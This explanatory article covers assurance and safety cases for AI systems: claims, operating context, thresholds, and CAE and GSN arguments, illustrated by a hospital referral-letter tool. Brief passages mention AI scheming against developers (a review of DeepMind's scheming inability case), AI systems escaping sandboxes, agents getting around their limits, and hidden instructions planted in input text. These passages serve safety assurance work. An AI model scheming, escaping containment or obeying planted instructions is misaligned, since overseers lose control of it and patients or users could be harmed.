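# Assurance cases for AI systems: how tests support claims about behaviour in use

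## What an assurance case is, and why test results need one

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated operating context. Engineers have written assurance cases for decades, mostly to show that reactors, oil platforms, railways and aircraft are acceptably safe. Since 2024, AI developers and government institutes have begun to write them for AI systems.

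Test results need an argument to connect them to claims about use. A test shows what a system did with certain inputs when the testers used it. Anyone deciding whether to use the system wants to know what it will do with other inputs and other people, which a score alone doesn't show. People often leave the connecting argument unstated, usually when they rely on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. According to *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), benchmark scores can become the de facto justification for deploying a system while missing the failures that matter most in practice.

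In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, for example, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave three large language models ten medical scenarios drafted by doctors. The models had to name possible conditions and say what the patient should do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. On average, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in the UK to work on the same scenarios. Some could consult one of the models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than people without one. The two groups did about equally well at deciding what the patient should do.

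The transcripts partly explain the drop. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, and users often left it out of their final answer. Neither exam-style medical questions nor trials with simulated patients predicted these failures. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better with the same public, but a higher score on the scenarios alone would not establish that. The 94.9% measured how well models did when they read complete case descriptions, whereas someone planning an advice service for the public needs to know how well people do when they use the models.

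### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper whose main example is automated driving, recommends asking which claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and on what assumptions, before asking what the score was. Assurance cases have a term for each part of that question.

A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about the system that the case is meant to support. "The tool is reliable" does not qualify, because nobody could say what would make it false. In ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current international vocabulary for the field, a claim sets limits on the value of a clearly defined property and on the uncertainty about that value, for a given period and under stated conditions. *Evidence* means the test results, records, analyses or observations on which the argument is based. The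 *argument* is the reasoning that explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. Writers set it out in prose or in one of several diagram notations. The *operating context* covers the users, tasks, inputs, tools, oversight and surroundings in which the system will work.

Suppose a hospital is considering buying a tool that reads referral letters from family doctors and flags the urgent ones. The supplier has tested the tool on old letters, and those results are evidence. The claim that matters to the hospital is that the tool will flag nearly all the urgent letters that arrive at its own clinics. The hospital would also need an argument for why performance on old letters, perhaps from another region, is relevant to future letters. The operating context includes the staff who open the flagged letters and what happens to the unflagged ones.

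The argument is the part that other approaches tend to omit. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, calls it the main novelty of the method. Standards and guidelines generally specify which evidence a developer must produce, without explaining why the committee that wrote them thought that evidence would be enough.

A *safety case* is an assurance case whose main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress that this is a claim about outcomes. A developer therefore has to do more than show that the design follows a recognised standard or that the testers used the best available techniques. The developer must also argue that the remaining risk is low enough, and readers presume at the start that the system is unsafe. The case also needs a definition of "low enough". In an illustrative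 sketch for a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available), Buhl and colleagues treat the risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more.

Under the definition ISO/IEC/IEEE adopted, an assurance case provides a "convincing and sound" argument. A sound argument has true premises from which the conclusion strictly follows, and real cases seldom meet that standard. As Rushby points out, nobody can test every path through software of even moderate size, so the arguments are usually *inductive*, meaning the premises strongly support the conclusion without proving it. There is also no generally accepted method for grading how strong an inductive argument is. The definition therefore works better as an aim than as a description of the documents engineers produce.

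### Testing a model and testing a system

A language model is a trained network that turns input text into output text. The system people use also includes the product builder's instructions, document sources, software tools, an interface and often a person who checks the result. Evidence about the model is not automatically evidence about these other parts. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) follows a typical chain of reasoning through four stages: answers to benchmark questions, the outputs of an application built on the model, the work after human review, and the consequences once an organisation relies on that work. A benchmark score measures only the answers. Using the same term, such as "legal reasoning", for every stage may hide which stages lack evidence.

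The omission has practical effects. Reynolds recounts how vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented or false content) because of how they had built them. A later evaluation measured hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. In medicine, hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that when researchers checked the model at a large academic centre, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. So many alerts can also make staff less attentive to them, which no test of the model alone would detect. The UK government's AI Security Institute holds that a full safety case for a current AI system needs arguments about people as well as models, for example about the knowledge and training of the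 relevant staff.

Engineers also distinguish *verification*, which is checking that a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which is checking that the system is right for its use. A system can pass the first check and fail the second. Developers of commercial aircraft software follow the DO-178C guidelines, which list 71 objectives for the most critical software, all directed at showing that the code correctly implements its requirements. As of 2015, Rushby knew of no serious aircraft incident that investigators had traced to faulty software. They had traced some to faulty requirements, where the software met its specification but the specification was wrong.

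The referral tool could fail in the same way. Suppose its specification were to flag every letter containing the word "urgent". Testers could verify that perfectly, and the tool would still miss the family doctor who describes alarming symptoms in measured language. (Medical researchers and machine-learning engineers also use "validation" more narrowly, for checking a model's accuracy on data that its developers did not train it on. A tool can pass that check too without being right for its use.)

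### From reactors to AI models

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. Rushby dates their use in reactor design to the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, when Parliament legislated for them. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), operators licensed under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 must still produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

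Other industries followed, often after a disaster. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that people who create risks should be responsible for controlling them, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. Soon afterwards a plant at Seveso in Italy released a large amount of dioxin, which led to a European directive requiring safety reports from hazardous sites. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and the inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. Rushby reports that notifiable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade of the industry adopting them.

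That figure is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of everything else operators changed after Piper Alpha. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, although most practitioners think they are. Critics have argued that safety cases provide a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very difficult to write and review.

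The early nuclear cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s the UK was considering an American reactor design that relied more heavily on computers, including for emergency shutdown, and the engineers working on the safety case found no good way to fit computer systems into a narrative of this kind. They responded by requiring an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. During the 1990s practitioners gave these arguments a stricter, layered structure. They later extended the approach from safety to security, environmental harm and general dependability, and adopted the broader name "assurance case".

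AI researchers and developers took up safety cases quickly. In March 2024 Clymer and colleagues published *Safety Cases*, an early framework for arguing that an advanced AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it lacks the ability, because controls contain it, or because it is trustworthy. That August the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), as it was then called, announced a research programme on safety cases. AISI noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included safety cases, or something close to them, in their plans for more capable models. In November AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an aspiration for the training of its models.

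Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety-case tradition, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left much of the method behind. In established industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired, whereas most of the AI cases justify a decision to deploy because testers have found no problem serious enough to prevent it. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that bird-strike tests are one step among many. The criticism is fair, and AI developers could document far more of their decisions than these cases usually include. But developers of large AI models mostly cannot explain how each part produces the behaviour of the whole, as an engine maker can.

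### Why AI systems are harder to assure

In a conventional safety case, engineers start from a precise specification. They search for hazards with established techniques such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They then support claims about each component with design checks, tests and sometimes formal proofs. Once the regulator accepts the safety case, it largely holds until the design changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments, and explains why modern AI disrupts nearly every part of this procedure.

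Engineers have little to verify a language model against, because nobody specifies what the model should do with each possible input. Developers instead train it on vast amounts of text with a simple objective, such as predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Engineers can still specify the software around the model and set limits on what the whole system may do, but the behaviour within those limits comes from training.

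For the same reason, developers train a model first and then find out what it can do. Some abilities and weaknesses may appear only with a new style of prompt, further training or access to more tools. This makes it hard to support a claim that a model *cannot* do something, because when testers fail to find an ability, the model may lack it or the testers may not have searched well enough. AISI therefore wants a separate argument to support such negative evidence, for instance that the *red team*, the group trying to break the safety measures, was skilled enough and had a good incentive to succeed.

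Often there is also no agreed right answer to score against. Testers fall back on expert consensus, or they compare the new system with an existing system or human practice that nobody ever formally certified, and conclude that the new one is no worse. For example, *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage* describes a planned systematic review of AI tools for handling referral letters. The plan is to measure performance as agreement with whatever reference standard each study used, and to interpret it in light of that study's clinical pathway and level of urgency, without assuming that it transfers to other settings. If two consultants at the invented hospital disagree about whether a letter is urgent, the tool's measured accuracy depends partly on whose judgement is used as the reference.

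Finally, the system may change without its owner doing anything. Aircraft software stays fixed after certification, but many AI applications send their inputs to a model that another company runs and updates, sometimes without notice. The referral tool could pass its tests in January and be running on a different model in March without the hospital knowing. The January results would then be evidence about a version no longer in use.

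Lee and colleagues note that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and systems that drift over time. In their account, AI differs in where the uncertainty lies and when it arises, with much of it remaining after design has finished and some after release.

### Who uses a case

A case usually informs a particular decision, such as whether to release, buy or license a system. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. Writing the case also helps developers, because setting out their reasoning step by step can expose gaps in their risk assessment.

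Buyers have a different interest, and often have evidence of their own. The hospital knows its letters, staff and waiting lists, while the supplier knows how it built and tested the tool. Reynolds argues that developers and deployers have to divide the work of gathering evidence, since no single party observes the whole chain from benchmark to consequences.

Independent reviewers read a case to find its flaws. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one such review, of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed to scheme, meaning to work covertly against its developers' intentions. The reviewers wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments that the original did not justify its conclusion. In one, they argued that the test results could not support the claim, partly because it was unclear what counted as part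 of the tested system and what tools and accumulated information it might have once in use.

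## Stating the claim and the operating context

An assurance case's *top claim* is the statement that everything else in the case supports. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case were questioning its top claim when they asked what counted as part of the tested system. Nobody can weigh the evidence for a top claim without knowing what it covers. If the supplier of the referral tool says only that "the tool is safe", readers can't tell which harm the supplier means or how often it may happen.

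Risk management standards put this work first, before anyone looks for hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that it determines which impacts later get attention, whom the organisation consults and how much risk it will accept.

### The parts of a claim

A usable top claim specifies the decision it supports, the property claimed, the exact system, the users and surroundings, the acceptance threshold, the period of validity and the exclusions.

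The decision comes first because it determines how much the other parts must establish. A hospital that wants to try the tool for three months, with clerks still reading every letter, can accept weaker evidence than one that wants the tool to sort letters on its own.

The *property* is what the system must or must not do, in words that two people would apply in the same way. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives two requirements for a self-driving car. The first describes the car's job, which includes getting into the right lane before a turn. The second is that the car never crosses a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Engineers can measure this second requirement, and only it concerns safety, which for Khlaaf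 means not harming others. A car could do its job while violating it. The hospital's claim needs a similarly precise definition of "urgent". It might count a letter as urgent if at least two of three consultants, reading it separately, would want to see the patient within two weeks.

The *system* is the exact configuration that will run, so a product name is not enough to identify it. For a product built on a language model, the description should give the model version, the prompt, the tools and data the model can reach, the safeguards, and the people who check its work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work near people, which wants an AI coding agent to write software for its products. The system boundary includes Google's Gemini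 2.5 model as RobotCorp has configured it, the agent's permissions, the checks on its code, and features that help the robots cope if harmful code gets through. It excludes the model as Google supplies it. RobotCorp's case depends on that model but includes no claim about it.

Makers of self-driving cars describe the users and surroundings in an *operational design domain*, which states the conditions in which the car should work properly, such as motorways in clear weather. Khlaaf extends the idea to other AI systems, with headings for the field of application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the groups that need protection, and the assets at stake. The heading for people separates roles that are often all called "human in the loop". One person may be there to correct errors, and another to slow the process down or be accountable for the result.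 If the hospital relies on a clerk to catch letters that the tool misses, the claim has to include that job, because a clerk who merely signs off the list will not catch them.

The acceptance threshold is how much failure the claim allows. The period of validity is how long the claim holds and what would end it early. RobotCorp's claim lasts three months, but if the company moves from Gemini 2.5 to a later version before then, it has to recheck the agent before the agent can add code to the products.

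Exclusions are the conditions and uses that the claim does not cover. Long (2026) writes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers usually concentrate on intended use and leave out deliberate misuse. Excluding a risk doesn't remove it, so somebody else must know about it and deal with it. Barrett and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to reuse DeepMind's case for RobotCorp. The original claim covered use inside Google, where the company could assume its own oversight of the model, but customers buy the model without that oversight. Suppliers of railway and car components provide written conditions of use for this reason, and Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do the same.

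### Rewriting "the tool is safe"

Suppose the hospital receives 40,000 referral letters a year, of which 1,600 (4%) are urgent. These and all later figures for the hospital are illustrative. The hospital replaces the supplier's sentence with two claims, one about the model and one about the system around it.

| Part | Model claim | System claim |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to let the tool set the order in which staff read letters | The same |
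| Property | Failing to flag an urgent letter | Delaying an urgent referral because of the tool |
| System | The named model version, its prompt and the flagging software | The same, plus the clerks, the consultants and the checks on unflagged letters |
| Users and surroundings | Typed letters from family doctors to this hospital's clinics | The same letters, with normal staffing |
| Threshold | At most 2% of urgent letters missed, shown at 95% confidence | At most 10 urgent referrals delayed a year |
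| Period | Twelve months, or until the supplier changes the model | Twelve months, or until the model, staffing or procedure changes |
| Exclusions | Handwritten letters, which clerks sort as before | Handwritten letters, and delays that would have happened without the tool |

A tool that missed 2% of urgent letters would miss 32 a year. To stay within 10 delays, staff would have to find at least 22 of those 32 before the patients lost any time, and act promptly on every letter the tool flagged. The system claim could therefore be false even if the model claim were true, for instance if clerks came to trust the tool and stopped looking through the unflagged letters. A worse tool might still meet the system claim if staff checked the unflagged letters more carefully.

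"Shown at 95% confidence" means that if the true miss rate were above 2%, the tool would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% probability of being true. The limit of 10 applies to the expected number of delays a year, not the count in any one year. If delays happened independently, at an average of exactly 10 a year, there would still be more than 10 in about four years out of ten. A year with 12 delays would therefore be a reason to investigate but would not refute the claim.

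The phrase "because of the tool" requires a comparison, since busy clerks already delay some urgent referrals without it. To count only the extra delays, the hospital has to record how often delays happen before it switches the tool on.

### Four strengths of claim

People can draw very different claims from the same test results. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* uses the example of a charity whose AI agent can read donor records and send emails, under an instruction not to disclose confidential information. Suppose the agent leaks nothing in 10,000 tests. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* distinguishes four claims that someone might then make:

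- Observation: the testers saw no leak in those tests.
- Evaluation: the agent passed the test suite.
- Generalisation: the agent will not disclose donor information in use.
- Impossibility: the agent cannot disclose it.

An accurate record of the tests is enough to support the observation. To say that the agent passed, the testers also need a pass mark and a reliable way to recognise a leak, including a partial or reworded one. To support the generalisation, they need an argument that the tests were similar enough to the charity's real work, with its real staff and donors.

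No number of clean tests can establish that the agent cannot disclose donor records. The instruction not to disclose them doesn't help much either, because it is only text that the model takes into account when it produces an answer. The charity would do better to remove the agent's access to the records. The agent then could not disclose them, provided the access controls worked and nobody pasted the records into a conversation.

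Both of the hospital's claims are generalisations that allow for some failures. The statement in a supplier's brochure that the tool found every urgent letter in a set of 500 would be only an observation. A claim that something cannot happen is best kept for narrow cases where the design can rule it out. For example, a tool with permission only to read letters cannot delete them, whatever the model produces.

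### Seven kinds of claim

Claims also differ in subject, and the subject affects which evidence can support them. Most claims about AI systems belong to one of seven kinds, shown here with examples from the hospital:

- Task performance: the tool misses at most 2% of urgent letters.
- Prohibited behaviour: the tool does not put one patient's details into another patient's summary.
- Lack of capability, also called an *inability claim*: the underlying model could not carry out a cyberattack on the hospital's network, even if someone tried to make it do so.
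- Resistance to attack: nobody can get a letter flagged by hiding instructions to the model in its text.
- Fair treatment of groups: the tool misses urgent letters about equally often for older and younger patients.
- Effects on people and institutions: the tool delays at most 10 urgent referrals a year.
- Soundness of process: the supplier kept the test letters separate from the letters it used for training.

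Performance and prohibited behaviour need separate claims because a single score can mix them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, observes that a task-completion rate counts a completed task as a success whether the robot used safe or unsafe means. A system that refuses nearly everything has the opposite problem, since it does nothing prohibited but is of no use.

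An inability claim is stronger than a claim about prohibited behaviour, because a model may be able to do something it normally refuses to do. Lee and colleagues also separate systems that lack a harmful ability from systems that have one but cannot use it because of outside controls. An argument that relies on those controls fails if someone removes them, for instance by stealing the model.

Resistance to attack is a matter of security. Khlaaf defines safety as preventing the system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing the surroundings, often an attacker, from harming the system. In the hospital, a security failure could also be a safety failure. A family doctor who learned that a certain phrase always triggers a flag could use it to move patients up the queue, and the patients behind them would wait longer.

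Claims about process support the other kinds but cannot replace them. Without the claim about separate test letters, the 2% figure would mean little, because the tool might have been trained on the answers.

### Setting the acceptance threshold

The hospital set its 2% threshold by deciding that it could tolerate 10 delays a year, estimating how many missed letters its staff would find, and calculating from these how many the tool could miss. The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate about the staff. Engineers in other fields sometimes derive targets from the risks people already face. For example, under the principle of minimum endogenous mortality, a new technical system must not add significantly to existing death rates.

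Another criterion is that the risk should be *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. Developers keep adding safety measures as long as the improvement justifies the cost. The standard becomes stricter as technology improves, which suits a field that changes as quickly as AI. But the best that developers can reasonably do may still be too dangerous. A traffic-sign recogniser that misreads one stop sign in 200 might be as good as current technology allows, but it would still be unfit to drive a car by itself.

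The hospital could also ask that the tool be no worse than its present practice. Developers of self-driving cars use a similar criterion when they aim for fewer crashes, on average, than human drivers have. Such a target is often easier to reach than one based on death rates, and easier to explain to the public, but it depends on measuring present practice fairly. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* warns that clinicians' past performance, taken out of context, may be an inappropriate benchmark for clinical AI in new or unforeseen situations. If present practice is poor, the comparison sets a low standard. A tool could also match the clerks' total number of misses while concentrating them on one group of patients, so an average should come with a separate claim about fairness.

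Safety engineers have proposed arguing separately that a system meets a numerical target and that its risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). For example, a driverless warehouse vehicle may have to recognise when a person gestures for it to go first. The target limits how often the vehicle may detect this gesture when nobody has made it. Showing that the vehicle meets the target requires tests on data that the developers did not use to build or tune the model. The ALARP argument relies mostly on development records, such as those showing that the developers kept trying better training settings until the gains levelled off. Each argument needs its own evidence because developers can meet the target without doing all they reasonably could, or do all they reasonably could and still build a vehicle that is not safe enough.

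The stricter criterion then determines how much work is needed. If the referral tool met the 2% target and the supplier could cheaply halve the number of misses, ALARP would require the supplier to do so. If the tool could not reach 2% at any reasonable cost, the hospital should not let it set the reading order, however much effort the supplier had made. In practice, both arguments are open to challenge because developers have limited evidence about which measures work best for AI, and numerical targets often rest on little experience of use. Operational data can strengthen both arguments over time.

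None of these methods settles who is entitled to set the acceptable level of risk. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* assumes no common level across applications, and a level set by one organisation may not suit another. The reviewers of DeepMind's case took "severe harm" to mean damage of more than $1 billion. Barrett and colleagues note that this is far more than many customers would accept, and that threshold would be of little use to RobotCorp, whose robots might injure a single worker. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, calls for sector-specific thresholds and for developers to take account of outside stakeholders when deciding what safety should cover.

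The supplier gains from a loose threshold while patients bear the delays, so the supplier should not set it. The hospital is responsible for the patients' care and is better placed to set the threshold, after consulting patients and family doctors and within any limits a regulator sets. It should do so before seeing the test results, because afterwards it would be tempted to pick a level the tool already meets. Someone at the hospital should also explicitly accept the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all the measures are in place, which here includes up to 10 delayed referrals a year.

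### Systems that are hard to bound

Long, a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance research community, doubts that this method carries over to highly capable AI. Designers have to draw a boundary around the parts of the world that make up the system, usually the parts they control. They overlook risks they are responsible for if the boundary is too narrow, and have to answer for risks they cannot control if it is too wide. Long argues that applying the method to an advanced AI system immediately raises the hard scientific problems of *agent foundations*, the theoretical study of what an agent is and how it relates to the world it acts in.

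The operating context can be hard to define. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge evidence that AI systems may break out of sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, so that their interaction with the world could become unbounded. A list of the tools developers gave the model would then be a poor description of what it can use. Harm is also hard to define. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" in AI has spread beyond its meaning in safety science to cover milder harms and new kinds of harm.

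Some of the difficulty in stating a claim and its operating context predates advanced AI. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes that the operating environment of an autonomous system, such as a delivery robot or an underwater vehicle, may be underspecified or even unknown when engineers design it. People can also disagree about which harms count as safety issues, such as whether car safety includes air pollution.

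The best way to handle a general-purpose model is to make a narrower claim about it. Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and that there is no standard method for assessing "generic" vehicles. Similarly, assessors can reach useful conclusions about a general-purpose model by assessing each intended use separately, without evaluating it for every conceivable task. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) likewise holds that frontier models in open settings need the same systematic treatment as narrow systems, within a wider case that covers social as well as technical matters.

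Engineers can also create a boundary where none exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes many techniques for limiting the autonomy, generality or intelligence of systems in safety-critical functions. The hospital could keep the referral tool off the internet and restrict its output to "flag" or "don't flag". The claim could then name a single harm, a delayed referral. Neither step requires a theory of agents or a general definition of harm.

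This answers Long well for the referral tool and for many other products. It is less convincing for an agent that might find a way around its limits, because designers would then need evidence that those limits hold against the agent itself. Barrett and colleagues see a recent incident involving an OpenAI agent as more a security engineering problem than a new conceptual one, but they allow that existing concepts might be inadequate for an AI far more capable than people.

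The reply also offers little to a developer that releases a general-purpose model to millions of users, because the developer cannot assess each use separately. Much of Long's objection stands in that case. A developer that cannot define the system, its surroundings or the harm has no basis for the top claim, and the people deciding on the release should know that beforehand.

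## Building the argument from claim to evidence

The hospital's system claim, that the tool will delay at most 10 urgent referrals a year, is too broad for any single test to settle. An assurance case divides a claim like this into smaller and smaller claims, until someone could check each one against a test result, a record or a document. Each step also needs a *warrant*, the stated reason why the smaller claims or the evidence are enough to support the larger claim. Readers who see only the claims and evidence have to guess the warrant, and they may guess wrongly.

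### Claims-Arguments-Evidence

The British safety consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a notation for such arguments. In a CAE diagram, each claim is a node, connected through an argument node to the smaller claims or evidence that support it. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives examples of claims about a product, such as that it is adequately safe while shutting down, and about the work behind it, such as that the designers are suitably qualified.

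In 2014 Bloomfield and Netkachova proposed a small set of standard steps for building CAE arguments. Each needs a different kind of warrant.

| Step | What the author does | What the warrant must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Divides a claim about a whole into claims about its parts | The parts cover the whole and are still acceptable when combined |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing | The two are alike in the ways that matter |
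| Concretion | Replaces a vague claim with a precise one | The precise claim captures what people meant by the vague one |
| Calculation | Works out one value from others | The formula is right and its conditions hold |
| Evidence incorporation | Supports a claim directly with evidence | The evidence is trustworthy and shows what the claim states |

The hospital has already taken one of these steps, concretion, by replacing "the tool is safe" with a limit on delayed referrals. The warrant for this step is that delay is the harm people at the hospital are worried about. If they are equally worried about the tool revealing patients' details, the warrant fails and the case needs another claim.

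*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on decomposition and substitution. One substitution replaces the claim that an AI system is bad at finding security flaws with the claim that it fails a particular set of test tasks. The warrant for this step is a *side-claim* that the tasks and test conditions represent real ones. As with any other claim, reviewers can dispute a side-claim and the author can support it with its own evidence.

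The warrant for breaking a claim into parts is easy to underestimate. Suppose the hospital found three ways the tool could cause delays and accepted up to five delays a year from each. Each limit might look tolerable, but together they would allow 15 delays a year, more than the top claim permits.

Evidence incorporation should support only a very narrow claim, such as that the tool missed 12 of 1,000 letters in a certain test. Moving from that claim to one about next year's letters requires a separate step, substitution, which needs its own warrant. Many weak cases combine the two steps, so the test report alone seems to establish a claim about the future.

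### Goal Structuring Notation

Many safety engineers use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, instead of CAE. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2021) defines six core elements, most of which have a close equivalent in CAE.

| Role in the argument | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that needs support | Claim | Goal (rectangle) |
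| How smaller claims support a larger one | Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) |
| A reference to results, records or analyses | Evidence | Solution (circle) |
| Scope and definitions | Text within the claim | Context (box with rounded ends) |
| The warrant | Side-claim | Justification or assumption (ovals marked J or A), or a further goal |

Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads connect a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond marks a goal that the author has not yet developed. The arrows must never form a loop, because a goal would then support itself. The hospital would create a loop if it used the consultants' labels to show that the tool was accurate, and then used the tool's agreement with those labels to show that the consultants were accurate.

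The two notations differ most in how they treat warrants. A GSN strategy only describes the reasoning, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club warns authors against hiding claims in it, because nothing lower in the diagram can then support them properly. An assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported. In a technical specification relating GSN to a more general model of assurance cases, the Club classes a justification as a claim the author treats as axiomatic. A warrant that somebody might reasonably doubt should instead be a goal with its own evidence, or the subject of a separate argument about how much confidence the step deserves.

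Authors can work down from the top claim or up from the evidence they already have. Working up is useful when a supplier hands over finished test reports, but it can lead to a case for whatever the reports happen to show. Using a notation makes an argument easier to follow and to dispute, but does not make it true.

### An argument for the referral tool

The list below breaks the hospital's system claim into parts. To catch letters the tool misses, a specialist nurse skims every unflagged letter on the day it arrives. The figures are illustrative.

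- **Claim 1.** The tool delays at most 10 urgent referrals a year.
  - *Argument:* decomposition by hazard, meaning each way the tool could cause a delay.
  - **Claim 1.1 (hazards).** The tool can delay an urgent referral only by failing to flag the letter, by flagging it in a way that leaves it unread, or by breaking down.
    - *Evidence:* the record of a workshop where clerks, consultants and the supplier traced every route a letter can take.
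  - **Claim 1.2.** Unflagged urgent letters cause at most 8 delays a year.
    - *Argument:* calculation from the number of urgent letters, the share the tool misses and the share of those that the nurse misses too.
    - **Claim 1.2.1 (model).** The tool misses at most 2% of urgent letters.
      - *Argument:* substitution of last year's letters for next year's.
      - **Claim 1.2.1.1 (data).** In a test on 1,000 urgent letters from last year, the tool missed 12.
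        - *Evidence:* the test report and the consultants' labels.
    - **Claim 1.2.2 (clinician check).** The nurse finds at least 75% of the urgent letters that the tool misses, before the patients lose any time.
      - *Evidence:* a trial in which the nurse found 85 of 100 such letters placed among ordinary ones.
  - **Claim 1.3.** Unread flagged letters and breakdowns cause at most 2 delays a year.
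    - *Evidence:* records from a pilot and a rehearsal of the procedure for breakdowns.
  - **Claim 1.4 (monitoring).** If the letters, the tool or the nurse's check changes enough to threaten these limits, the hospital will notice within a month and go back to its old procedure.
    - *Evidence:* the plan for monthly audits and the results of the first one.

The calculation under claim 1.2 multiplies 1,600 urgent letters by 2% and then by 25%, which gives 8 delays a year. Its warrant depends on which letters the nurse saw in the trial. The tool and the nurse may well struggle with the same letters, such as those from the family doctor who describes alarming symptoms in measured language. A nurse who finds 90% of all urgent letters might find only half of those the tool has missed, which would mean 16 delays a year. The trial therefore used only letters that this tool or an earlier version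 had failed to flag.

The argument includes Claim 1.4 because all the other evidence comes from before or during the pilot, but the top claim covers the twelve months after it.

The substitution under claim 1.2.1 also needs a warrant. Written out in full, it might read:

The miss rate in the test is a good guide to the miss rate on next year's urgent letters for five reasons. The hospital drew the 1,000 letters at random from all the typed urgent letters it received last year. Three consultants labelled them without seeing the tool's output, using the definition of "urgent" in the top claim. The supplier never had the letters, so it could not have trained or adjusted the tool on them. The test used the same model version, prompt and software that the hospital will use. The hospital plans no change to its clinics, referral forms or catchment area that would bring in different kinds of letters.

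Someone can check each sentence of the warrant. The hospital's records will show how it drew the sample, and a contract or access log will show whether the supplier could have seen the letters. The hospital can also use the warrant to judge when to distrust the 2% figure. If a neighbouring hospital closed and its patients began to arrive, the warrant's last sentence would be false, and last year's letters would be a poorer guide.

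### A claim with evidence but no argument

Suppose the supplier offered a much shorter case:

- **Claim.** The tool misses at most 2% of this hospital's urgent letters.
  - *Evidence:* the supplier's validation report, which records 98% accuracy.

The two figures measure different things. Accuracy covers all letters, and only 4% of the hospital's letters are urgent, so a tool that flagged nothing would be 96% accurate. At 98% accuracy, the tool would make 800 errors on the hospital's 40,000 letters. If all 800 were missed urgent letters, the tool would miss half of the 1,600 urgent letters, and the reported accuracy would still be correct.

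The supplier has skipped two steps in the argument. The first is to calculate the miss rate from the overall accuracy, which is impossible without knowing how many of the errors were misses. The second is to infer the miss rate on the hospital's letters from the rate on the supplier's.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club calls such errors "leaps of faith". In one of its examples, an author claims that a factory press is safe to operate because a cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. The argument leaves out the claim that the cage deals with one hazard, the operator's hands getting caught in the drive machinery. Once the author states that claim, a reader can ask whether the press has other hazards.

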